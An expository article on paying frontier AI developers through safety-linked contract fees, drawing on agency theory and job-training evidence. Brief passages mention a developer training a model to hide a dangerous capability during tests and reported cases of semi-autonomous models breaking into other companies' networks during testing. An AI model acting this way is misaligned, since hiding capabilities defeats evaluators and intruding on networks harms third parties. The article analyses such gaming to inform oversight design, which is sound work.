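# Distortion and noise in AI safety metrics used to set contract fees

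## Paying a developer according to a safety measure

A safety-linked fee is a contract payment that rises or falls with a number meant to track how safe the contractor's work is. A government (the "buyer") might use one when it hires a private laboratory (the "developer") to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and wants safety to be part of what it pays for.

The buyer cannot watch most of the work it cares about. Safety work in a laboratory looks much like other work, because the same engineers do both on the same machines. They decide how many harmful documents to remove from the training data, how long to look for flaws before a release, and whether a worrying test result calls for retraining or only a footnote. Economists know this problem well. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the theory, describes the usual sequence,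 in which the two sides sign a contract, the contractor chooses actions the buyer cannot see, chance also affects the result, and the payment depends on the final number.

The buyer wants the work's true value, which here is mainly a reduction in expected harm. A fee formula can't use that directly, because the worst harms are rare, may occur years after the last invoice, and can't be counted when safety work prevents them. Gibbons assumes a general version of this obstacle, that no court will enforce a contract based on the contractor's total contribution. So the buyer instead uses a performance measure, a number that both sides can verify and use to set a fee.

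The contract could also set a fee that doesn't depend on safety. The law, its reputation and the convictions of its staff would still give the developer reasons to take some care, so a safety-linked fee is worth using only if it adds to these.

### Four kinds of contract

Part 16 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the US government's purchasing rules, describes the main ways to pay a contractor.

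- Under a firm-fixed-price contract the contractor receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs it. Every dollar it saves is profit, including a dollar saved on safety work that the specification forgot to mention.
- Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract the buyer reimburses allowable costs and adds a fee that stays the same whether costs run high or low. Safety work then costs the developer little and earns it nothing extra.
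- An incentive-fee contract contains a formula, written in advance, that raises the fee when the contractor beats a target and cuts it when the contractor misses. The official examples of things to measure include a missile's range and an aircraft's speed.
- Under an award-fee contract, officials judge the contractor's performance over a period against written criteria and decide, at the government's sole discretion, how much of a set pool it has earned. The rules reserve this for work too complex or uncertain for objective targets.

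A safety measure fits most naturally into the incentive-fee formula. The fee rate is then the change in the fee per unit of the measure, and economists call a low rate a low-powered incentive.

Under the contracting rules, formula incentives apply to performance targets, not minimum requirements, so a buyer could make one level of safety a condition of the contract and pay extra only for safety above it. But a contract with any non-cost incentive must also include a cost incentive or a cost constraint, so a developer could be rewarded both for a better safety number and for spending less on the same job. A fixed price can serve as the constraint, since the rules allow non-cost incentives in fixed-price contracts. According to the same rules, focusing a contract on only one of cost, technical performance and delivery may jeopardise control over the other two.

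Fixed price is the official default. An executive order of April 2026 requires the head of an agency to approve a written justification for most large contracts of other kinds, with a threshold of $100 million for the Pentagon. Research and development contracts are exempt. A project to build frontier AI would probably count as research and development, so the buyer could choose from most types of contract.

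### Noise, distortion and gaming

Suppose a parent hires a tutor to teach a child algebra and pays partly by test score. The test is fair, with questions drawn at random from the whole syllabus, but it has only ten of them. A child who can solve 70 per cent of the syllabus will get six, seven or eight right in only about 70 per cent of sittings, so the tutor's pay depends partly on which questions are drawn. Such variation in a measure, which the contractor's actions do not cause, is called noise. Adding questions reduces it. On a test of a hundred questions, the same child scores between 60 and 80 about 98 times in 100.

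Now the parent switches to a test of two hundred questions, all on multiplication tables. The score is very precise, but a sensible tutor will spend the lessons on multiplication tables, and adding two hundred more such questions would not change that. This problem is called distortion, a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that raise true value. A measure without distortion is called congruent, or aligned, meaning that each action the contractor can take changes the measure and true value in the same proportion.

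The vocabulary comes largely from the economist George Baker. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that paying on a measure other than the buyer's own objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even to a contractor who doesn't mind risk. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) described performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk, the second of which corresponds to noise. Gibbons argues, based on a formal model, that distortion is the more important fault.

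A contractor games a distorted measure when it improves the number, or the report of the number, through actions that do not raise true value. Gaming can be fraudulent or legal. Gibbons repeats several cases from business. At Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, at some cost to the firm. Sears paid its repair-shop mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and California officials were preparing to shut the repair business across the state when Sears dropped the pay plan in 1992.

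The shape of the pay formula can also cause problems. For instance, a bonus for reaching a threshold gives the contractor no reason to improve further after reaching it.

Paying for measured output sometimes works. Gibbons cites a firm that installed car windscreens and switched its workers from salaries to pay per windscreen. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new terms attracted people who were good at the job. But it is easy to check whether a windscreen has been installed, and Gibbons suspects that few supply contracts are so narrowly defined and easily monitored. Building a safe AI system is much harder to define and monitor than installing windscreens.

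### Three candidate measures

Three numbers that already exist in AI could go into a fee formula.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a company's network. Developers run most of these tests on their own models and choose which results to publish when they release a system. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR also test some models, usually with access granted by the developer. A low score could mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did not try very hard to elicit it.

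In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system do what its developer has forbidden. The attack success rate is the share of the test's attack goals that human or automated graders judge the testers to have achieved. Developers' own teams measure this rate, as do the firms they hire, government institutes, and academic groups with public sets of attacks. A system has no single attack success rate, because the result depends on who attacks, for how long, and what the graders accept as success.

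An incident count is the number of harmful or unauthorised events reported for a system over a period. Public databases compile these events largely from press coverage, and many become known only because the developer discloses them, so a developer that keeps quiet would have a lower count. The AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* refers to recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own semi-autonomous models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

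In all three cases, the party that would collect the fee also produces much of the measurement, or at least controls the access needed to produce it. That alone doesn't disqualify a measure, since companies also prepare their own accounts and auditors check them. But the fee would reward that party for improving the measured result even if the system became no safer, so the buyer has to ask whether that would be cheaper than making the system safer.

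For each measure, it is useful to list the actions that would move it, what each would cost the developer, and which of them make the system safer. In an invented example, a contract pays $1 million for every percentage point by which the attack success rate falls below a target of 10 per cent. The developer can reach 4 per cent either by training the model against the particular attacks the testers used last time, for $200,000, or by building a defence that also works against attacks nobody has tried yet, for $5 million. Both earn a fee of $6 million, so the first leaves a profit of $5.8 million and the second $1 million. Doubling the fee rate would raise both profits by $6 million, and the first option would still be $4.8 million more profitable.

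Real figures for what it costs a developer to lower its attack success rate are harder to find, and those costs include more than engineering. A developer can also lower the rate by making the system refuse more requests, which costs little to implement but a lot in lost customers. If the buyer's own staff use the system, it will refuse more of their requests too.

### What governments have signed so far

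The Pentagon has been buying from the leading American AI laboratories since mid-2025. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million award to OpenAI for prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains". The notice describes the award as a "fixed amount" agreement and an "other transaction", which lets the Pentagon commission prototypes outside most ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon put only $1,999,998 into the agreement at signing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, shows a total of about $2.0 million as late as March 2026. If that record is complete, the $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon had committed about 1% of it by then.

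In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office extended the programme, naming Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for awards of up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype agreement.

More than 400 pages of these contracts came out through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes a close partnership in which engineers build tools for everything from logistics to intelligence. According to the AI Now Institute, the companies had to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which are predictions of the dangers their own products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest,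 and she prefers independent assessment. Her objection applies even without a safety-linked fee, but such a fee would add to the conflict because a company would lose money by forecasting serious risks.

One disputed clause comes closer to measuring the model's behaviour. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated OpenAI contract included a request for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the executed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, the reporting does not connect refusal rates with payment. The episode does suggest that if the Pentagon wrote its own measure, it might start with usefulness rather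 than caution.

Later agreements treat safeguards mainly as limits on use. When eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on classified networks, the Pentagon did not say what it was paying them, and its chief technology officer called guardrails "negotiable", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a ban on the deliberate surveillance of Americans, which restrains the buyer but gives little information about how well the developer has done its safety work.

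The strongest financial pressure in this record is the threat of losing the business. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over safeguards on military use of its model, and the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its tools. By September 2026, the department was close to moving its classified AI work elsewhere, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other laboratories will have noticed that a supplier was losing its place because of its position on safeguards.

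No known fee in these deals is tied to a safety measure. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon redacted much of what it released and some of the May 2026 agreements still awaited formal contracts. The evidence also covers only American defence work. Other governments' contracts may have different terms, as may proposals for a joint public project that hires private laboratories. For now, evidence on what contractors do when money depends on a measure has to come from other fields: job training, vehicle emissions, the guarding of sensitive sites, and workplace injuries.

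## Why misalignment can cost more than noise

Gibbons begins his account of distortion with a 1975 management article by Steven Kerr. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Counting the complaints more carefully would not have helped, because most overpayments didn't lead to one.

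Kerr blames such schemes partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. A buyer of frontier AI has both problems, since a fee formula needs a number that both sides can verify. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a seemingly inconsistent reward can be sensible. That may well be true of a buyer who wants a system to be both useful and safe. But the buyer can't learn from examples how much a bad measure costs, or whether to base less of the fee on it or none.

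Gibbons acknowledges that the standard economic model of the time assumes the measure captures everything the employer cares about apart from wages, so it can't represent the problem in Kerr's title. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, removed this limitation by letting the contractor divide its work among several tasks. In 1994, Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie simplified this model into the version most later economists use. Baker, in papers of 1992, 2000 and 2002, worked out what makes one measure a better basis for pay than another.

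### The model

Suppose the developer can do two kinds of work, in amounts a₁ and a₂. True value depends on both, and on luck:

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + luck

Each f is the true value that one more unit of that work creates. The performance measure depends on the same work, but with its own weights:

p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The noise has mean zero and variance σ². The fee is s + bp, where s is a fixed sum and b is the fee rate. The work costs the developer ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The developer's aversion to risk is r. A risk-averse developer values a fluctuating fee less than a certain fee with the same average, and in this model the difference is ½rb²σ².

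After signing, the developer decides how much of each kind of work to do. Increasing a₁ raises the expected fee at the rate bg₁ and raises costs at the rate a₁, so the developer increases it until a₁ = bg₁. Likewise, a₂ = bg₂. Neither formula contains f, so even if the developer knows which work makes the system safer, the fee gives it no reason to act on that knowledge.

Together, the buyer and the developer gain the true value, minus the cost of the work, minus the cost of the risk. The fee itself drops out, because it only moves money from one to the other. If f·g stands for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and |g|² for g₁² + g₂², the expected joint surplus is

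b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²)

and the fee rate that makes this as large as possible is

best b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

The surplus rises until the fee rate reaches this best value, then falls, returning to zero at twice that rate. Above that, the two sides would do better with a flat fee.

If the buyer could watch the work and simply order it, it would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, for a surplus of ½|f|². Economists call this outcome the first best. According to Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, the best contract on the measure p achieves the following share of it:

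cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

θ is the angle between f and g when both are drawn as arrows from the same point. If the arrows point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the measure is congruent. If they are at right angles, the cosine is 0 and no fee rate raises the surplus. Budde takes the surplus formula from Feltham and Xie. Baker had already proposed the cosine as an index of distortion, and Budde squared it so that it equals a share of surplus.

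Noise affects only the other factor, which equals 1 if the developer is risk-neutral (r = 0). It also approaches 1 as the buyer averages more tests, because the average of n independent tests has variance σ²/n. Neither risk neutrality nor averaging changes cos²θ, which depends only on how the developer's work affects the measure and true value.

The best fee rate alone is a poor guide to a measure's quality. Gibbons points out that the rate should be low whenever the developer can move the measure a long way without creating much value, and changing the units can have that effect. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, add that for risk-averse contractors, the best rate first rises and then falls as a measure becomes more responsive to their work. It rises because the measure becomes worth using, and falls because a smaller payment then buys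 the same effort.

### A worked example

Let a₁ be real safety work and a₂ be gaming, such as tuning a system to the exact questions in a test. Gaming creates no true value, so f = (1, 0). Suppose the measure has no noise but responds to both activities, with g = (0.6, 0.8).

The cosine is 0.6, so the best contract achieves 36% of the first-best surplus. The best fee rate is 0.6, and the developer responds with 0.36 units of safety work and 0.48 units of gaming. This creates 0.36 of true value at a cost of 0.18, leaving a surplus of 0.18, compared with 0.5 in the first best. Gaming accounts for 64% of the developer's costs at any fee rate.

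For a congruent measure, g = (1, 0), with enough noise that rσ² = 1, the best fee rate is 0.5. At that rate the developer does half a unit of safety work and no gaming. The surplus after the costs of work and risk is 0.25, or 50% of the first best. This very noisy measure therefore yields more surplus than the perfectly precise one, and would continue to do so until rσ² exceeded about 1.78.

Repeating the tests widens the gap. If rσ² = 1 for a single test of either measure, the shares of the first best are:

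| Tests averaged | Distorted measure | Congruent measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 10 | 33% | 91% |
| 100 | 36% | 99% |

This assumes the errors in the tests are independent. If the same faulty program grades every test, averaging will not remove its mistakes.

When the measure is distorted, raising the fee rate to get more safety work can leave the contract worse than a flat fee. At the best rate, 0.6, the developer does only 0.36 units of safety work, when the ideal is 1. A rate of about 1.67 would get the full unit, but it would also get 1.33 units of gaming, and the developer would spend about 1.39 to create a true value of 1. Any rate above 1.2, twice the best rate, is worse than a flat fee.

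Gaming can do harm as well as waste money. For instance, a developer might train a model to hide a dangerous capability during tests, so that nobody guards against it. Suppose each unit of gaming destroys half a unit of true value, so f = (1, −0.5). The same noiseless measure now achieves about 3% of the first best. (The share is 4% if the benchmark doesn't let the ideal developer do a negative amount of gaming.) The best fee rate falls to 0.2, and a flat fee is better than any rate above 0.4. A buyer who chose a rate of 0.6 because they assumed gaming was harmless would therefore do worse than with a flat fee. If each unit of gaming destroyed 0.75 units of value, the measure would be useless at any positive fee rate.

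### Why a good correlation isn't enough

Gibbons, drawing on Baker's 2000 paper, argues that it is a mistake to choose a safety measure by how closely it has tracked real harm in the past. His example is a company's share price and the accounting earnings of one of its divisions. The two may be highly correlated because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager paid on earnings will therefore neglect the long run, even if earnings and the share price have moved together closely.

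In a more extreme case of the model, true value depends only on safety work, the measure depends only on gaming, and the same luck affects both. If the developer has always done about the same amount of each, value and the measure will have been almost perfectly correlated, because luck caused nearly all the variation. Yet a fee based on the measure would encourage only gaming. For AI systems, the number of users is an obvious candidate for this shared luck. A system that suddenly becomes popular will probably do more harm and draw more complaints, so complaints will track harm even if the developer can easily reduce them by hiding the complaint form.

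A measure that responds only to safety work but is very noisy may show no correlation with true value in the historical record. It would still achieve 100% of the first best if the developer is risk-neutral. Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise", because a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions.

Distortion does not always lose more of the surplus than noise does. The two factors multiply, and either can be the smaller one. A measure with a cosine of 0.9 loses only 19% of the surplus to distortion, and with enough noise (rσ² = 9, if |g| = 1) it loses 90% of what remains. The claim that distortion matters more is better read as advice to look for it first. Buyers know how to reduce noise, but distortion is hard even to detect, because the historical record, the evidence a buyer is most likely to have, can be misleading about it. More useful evidence would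 come from cases where a developer changed what it was doing and someone recorded what happened to both the measure and the harm. Even that evidence may stop applying, since a measure can behave differently once money depends on it.

### When tasks compete for attention

The model above assumes that more gaming does not make safety work harder. Gibbons warns that this assumption rules out a potentially important case. A laboratory has a limited number of good engineers and limited computing time, so an engineer who is polishing a test score isn't looking for flaws that the test misses.

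Holmstrom and Milgrom built much of their analysis around such competition. They ask why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and can be very disruptive. Punctuality is easy to measure, but courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice aren't. They assume that the contractor's costs depend only on the total attention given to the job, and that the contractor will willingly give some attention for a fixed wage. They also assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without some care that nobody can measure.

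With a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to favour one kind of attention over the other, so it can follow the homeowner's wishes. A bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on anything else. The contractor then puts all its attention into punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. The best fee rate is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and punctuality is measured without error.

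Real contractors don't respond so sharply, and a safety-linked fee would not eliminate all other safety work. The more general result is more plausible: the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive should be on the task that is easy to measure. To choose a fee rate for a test, a buyer therefore has to know which safety work the test leaves out and whether the same people do both the tested and untested work, in addition to studying the test itself.

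Kerr calls the cost-plus contract a folly because it rewards spending while the government hopes for economy. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole suggesting that concern for quality helps explain why governments use it. Both points seem right, because a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee is bad at discouraging waste but doesn't pull engineers away from work that is hard to measure.

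Holmstrom and Milgrom offer indirect evidence. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because they own its long-term value, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it deteriorate. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a developer that hands its model to the government should face weaker incentives on short-term measures than one that keeps the model and lives with its reputation. The reasoning applies only in part, because much of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on people who are neither the owner nor the buyer.

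Their theory also suggests splitting the work between two contractors. One would do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other would do the rest for a fixed fee. A buyer could do this with some safety work, such as outside testing, but it would be much harder to separate the choice of training data from the rest of training.

The damage from distortion also depends on how tasks affect each other's costs. In Budde's example, only one of two tasks creates value, but the measure rewards both equally. If the tasks don't affect each other's costs, the measure achieves 50% of the first best for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. If each task makes the other cheaper, the share in his example rises to 75%, because a contractor who does one will also do some of the other. Reversing the interaction in his formula, so that each task makes the other more expensive, cuts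 the share to 25%. The arrows f and g are the same in all three cases. So a buyer who knows exactly what a test rewards still needs to know how the laboratory's tasks interact to estimate the damage.

A flat fee doesn't remove every temptation to focus on the measure either. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected such pay to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good scores can bring a later pay rise or a better class. Developers likewise want good published results to attract customers and win future contracts. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, such motives can even make a distorted measure useful, if its distortion offsets the contractor's existing tendency to concentrate on something else. But a buyer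 would have to understand the developer's other motives very well to use this.

### When tasks differ in cost

*Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) finds that a congruent measure is guaranteed to beat an equally noisy but distorted one only when every task is equally costly to the contractor and no task affects the cost of another. Two measures are equally noisy here if they have the same ratio of |g|² to σ².

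Suppose a developer can do two useful kinds of safety work. Careful redesign creates three times as much value per unit as routine filtering but costs nine times as much at any given level. A congruent measure would give redesign three times the weight of filtering. With the same noise and risk aversion as in the congruent example above, the best measure under Schnedler's formula gives redesign only 0.6 times the weight of filtering. If redesign were far more expensive still, the best measure would give it almost no weight.

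A measure that favours tasks requiring less effort gets more work out of the developer for the same amount of risk. This is because the developer responds more strongly to payment for those tasks, not because it needs a push towards them. The buyer accepts a worse mix of work in return for a steadier fee. Schnedler shows that if the definition of noise accounts for these differences in effort, the congruent measure is again the best.

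The objection has limited scope for a safety-linked fee. It depends on risk aversion, because if r = 0, the ideal weights in Schnedler's formula are proportional to f, whatever the tasks cost. It also doesn't justify rewarding pure gaming, since a task that creates no true value and doesn't affect the cost of other tasks has an ideal weight of zero, however low its own cost. Budde's example shows an exception when tasks interact. If the worthless task lowers the cost of the useful one and the contractor is sufficiently risk-averse, a measure that rewards both can beat a congruent measure with the same signal-to-noise ratio.

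Schnedler's more troubling point, at least for a government buyer, is that the buyer needs to know the developer's costs. In the worked example, safety work and gaming cost the same. If gaming costs a quarter as much as safety work, the noiseless distorted measure achieves about 12% of the first best instead of 36%, and the best fee rate falls from 0.6 to about 0.2. A buyer who kept the rate at 0.6 would do worse than with a flat fee. Gaming is often cheap, so this case is plausible. Only the developer is likely to know how cheap it is, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate the cost.

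### When noise does matter

The noise factor is harmless if r is zero, and Gibbons suggests that risk aversion may matter less for firms than for individuals. A change of a few million dollars in the fee will hardly matter to a big laboratory, but it might matter to the managers who decide how to respond if their bonuses depend on the fee.

Data on ordinary pay give the theory only modest support. If noise were expensive, employers in uncertain businesses should use less incentive pay. Canice Prendergast, in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), reviews studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises and finds that the evidence for this prediction is weak. Noise may cost less than the model implies, or employers in uncertain businesses may leave more decisions to their staff and so have more need for incentive pay. In either case, a buyer shouldn't reject a congruent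 measure merely because it fluctuates.

Noise is a much bigger problem when the event that matters is rare. Suppose that safety work would halve the yearly chance of a disaster, from 2% to 1%. Over a five-year contract, the chance of seeing no disaster rises from about 90% to about 95%. The buyer will probably see no disaster either way, and it can't repeat the five years the way it could repeat a test a hundred times.

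A higher fee rate would make up for this only if the developer could pay. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, halving the risk is worth $100 million a year. To give the developer that incentive, the buyer would have to charge it the full $10 billion when the disaster happens. If the contract only lets the buyer take back a $200 million fee, halving the risk is worth $2 million a year to the developer. The measure is well aligned, since the developer can improve it only by making disaster less likely, but the incentive is too weak. A somewhat distorted test that gives a result every month could well be a better basis for the fee, so the usual ranking of distortion and noise can reverse for the harms that a buyer of frontier AI worries about most.

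Smaller developers reach this limit sooner. Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* studies a contractor who doesn't mind risk but has little money, and whose only free measure is distorted. The buyer can improve the evaluation by investing in extra measures itself or by delegating that job to a supervisor, and delegation is better once the free measure is distorted enough. For AI, this would favour an outside evaluator over a second metric from the developer, although the evaluator will need a contract too.

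### Payment at a threshold

So far the fee has changed steadily with the measure, but many real contracts pay a lump sum for reaching a target. As Gibbons explains, James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a step like this in the pay schedule can do better than any straight line in the simplest one-task model. The contractor gets the full wage unless the result is terrible. Fear of losing that wage keeps the contractor working, and because terrible results almost never happen, it bears hardly any risk.

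This depends on the contractor choosing its effort once, before seeing any results. In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a contractor who acts every day and sees each result as it arrives. Under certain assumptions, the best contract is then one where the fee rises at a constant rate with the measured result. If the fee instead jumps when the contractor reaches a target, the incentive changes from day to day, depending on how close the contractor is to the target.

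Suppose a contract pays $10 million if the attack success rate is 5% or lower. A developer at 15% may decide it can't reach the target and do nothing, and a developer at 2% already qualifies. But a developer at 5.2% can earn the whole $10 million by lowering its rate by 0.2 percentage points, which is $50 million per point. In the model, a fee rate more than double the best one is worse than no incentive, and the effective rate can be very high close to a threshold. A developer that wouldn't rig a test for a small, gradual payment might do so for $10 million at once.

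The threshold also gives a developer a reason to care how noisy the test is, even if the developer is risk-neutral. Suppose the true attack success rate for its system is 7%, so it should fail. On a test with 1,000 attack goals, its chance of scoring 5% or less is under 1%. On a test with 20 goals, where one successful attack still counts as a pass, its chance is about 59%. If it can take the small test three times and submit the best result, its chance rises to about 93%. A developer with a true rate of 3% would prefer the large test, because it would almost never fail that one but would fail the small one about 12% of the time. A buyer can learn something from which test a developer asks for, but the buyer would do better to set the number of attack goals and attempts itself.

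If next year's target depends on this year's result, the developer has a reason to manipulate the starting point. Gibbons mentions the salespeople of Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting firm, who earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than in the previous year. In 1989 the firm faced lawsuits alleging that its salespeople had overstated how much customers used the service in order to sell them more. A developer could keep its next target low less noticeably, by saving an improvement until the next contract period. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which contractors hold back because good performance leads to a tougher standard later.

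Gibbons also cites research on how people respond to bends and steps in pay schedules. It covers executives whose bonuses had floors and ceilings, workers with quotas, and mutual funds. Funds that did very well attracted a disproportionate amount of new money, and some supposedly conservative funds took more risk as a result. These studies are good evidence that the shape of a pay schedule changes behaviour. They don't measure how strong a response a safety test would provoke, and a fund manager can change a portfolio far faster than a laboratory can retrain a model.

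Theorists disagree about whether a buyer should avoid thresholds altogether. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, find that a fixed bonus for beating a threshold is the best contract under general conditions, even though the manager controls the portfolio's risk. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, assume the contractor can add noise to its results at no cost and without changing their average. If the contractor is indifferent to risk and can't pay penalties, they find that a fee that rises at a constant rate with results is best, because it removes any reason to gamble. Their model is a closer fit for a developer that can choose the size of a test or how often to take it, because that developer can add noise at almost no cost.

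## Job-training agencies paid by results

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, American job-training agencies worked under payment thresholds of this kind. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded training for people on low incomes, and agencies whose trainees did well in the job market received extra money. About 620 local agencies ran the programme, each with a monopoly in its area (Barnow and Smith, 2004, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*). Another programme replaced it in 2000.

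The statute defined the true value of the training fairly clearly, as the resulting increase in employment and earnings and fall in welfare dependence. But measuring these effects requires comparing what happened to trainees with what would have happened without the training, which nobody can observe. The benefits could also take years to appear, and agencies needed feedback sooner. So the Department of Labor rewarded agencies for the jobs and wages trainees had when they left, or soon afterwards.

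The government also ran a large randomised experiment on JTPA training, so economists could compare the measures used to set agencies' payments with an independent estimate of the training's benefit. This comparison is rarely possible.

### How an agency earned an award

*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) collects the rules that 16 states used between 1987 and 1989. In 1987 all seven federal measures were taken when a trainee officially exited the programme. The four for adults were the share with a job on that day, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage of those with jobs, and the cost per person employed. In 1988 the US Department of Labor added measures taken 13 weeks after exit and told each state to choose at least eight from a list of twelve. It later dropped the exit-date measures, in 1990 according to Barnow and Smith and after 1992 according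 to Courty and Marschke.

An agency had to beat a standard to be paid. To set the standard for most measures, the department started from a level that about three-quarters of agencies had exceeded in the previous two years. It then adjusted that level for local unemployment and the kinds of people the agency had enrolled. In one worksheet for a hypothetical agency, these adjustments lower the required employment rate from 62.4% to 56.6%.

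Each state set a different rule for how an agency's results determined its award. Georgia paid the full award to agencies that met the standards, while Illinois kept raising the award until an agency was 40% above the standard.

The average award in 1987 was about 7% of an agency's budget, and the largest was 57%. Agencies had to spend at least 70% of an award on training. They could use the rest for staff pay, but only three of 30 administrators in one survey said they paid bonuses from it. Courty and Marschke suggest that managers wanted the awards for other reasons, including a bigger budget, credit for local politicians and their own professional reputations.

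The rules contained some obvious distortions. A trainee who entered the programme with a job and still had the same job on leaving the programme counted as a success. Barnow and Smith report that the department had wrongly believed that virtually everyone was unemployed on entry. The main measures were also averages, so an agency that cared only about its score would have enrolled just its most promising applicant. Mississippi tried to counter this by reserving some award money for agencies that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

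Agencies also responded to the details of the adjustment formula. Enrolling people from a group with historically poor results lowered the standard an agency had to meet, so the formula in effect set how much the agency gained from enrolling each kind of trainee. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that when the formula became more favourable to a group, agencies enrolled more of its members, and that the additional people were weaker performers within the group. Here the incentive probably worked as its designers intended, since they wanted to stop agencies from avoiding people who were hard to place.

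### Choosing the exit date

The measures covered only people who had officially left the programme during the year. The exit date determined when the agency checked whether a trainee had a job, and which programme year (July to June) the result counted towards. An agency could therefore raise its score by choosing when to report good and bad results, without improving anyone's training.

Suppose the standard is a 60% employment rate. By late June an agency has recorded 100 exits, 62 of them with jobs, and has ten more trainees who have finished their courses but found no work. If it records those ten now, its rate falls to 56% and it loses the award. If it waits until July, its rate stays at 62% and it gets the award. An agency with only 50 successes in 100 exits can't reach 60% this year, so it has an incentive to record its ten unemployed trainees immediately and keep them out of next year's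 average.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke examined data from 1987 to 1989 and found that job-training agencies reported outcomes strategically to maximise their awards. They then asked whether this was merely an accounting trick or took time and other resources away from training.

In a chapter of the 2011 book *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, Courty and Marschke point out that a buyer can simply discount the reported results if manipulation uses no resources and the buyer knows how much of it to expect. If agencies spend resources on manipulation, discounting the results won't recover them. Manipulation that uses no resources can still do indirect harm, because a buyer who doesn't notice it will reward the agencies that manipulate most.

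The 2004 study found that the strategic reporting harmed the programme's true goal, so it affected more than the reported results. Courty and Marschke later called this part of their work an "attempted estimation" of the lost efficiency. The estimate is more reliable as evidence that the timing did harm than as a guide to how much harm to expect elsewhere.

### The paid measures and the benefit of training

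The National JTPA Study was a randomised experiment involving about 20,000 people at 16 agencies. Researchers randomly gave accepted applicants access to the training or barred them from it for 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings is an estimate of the programme's effect that doesn't depend on the agencies' reports.

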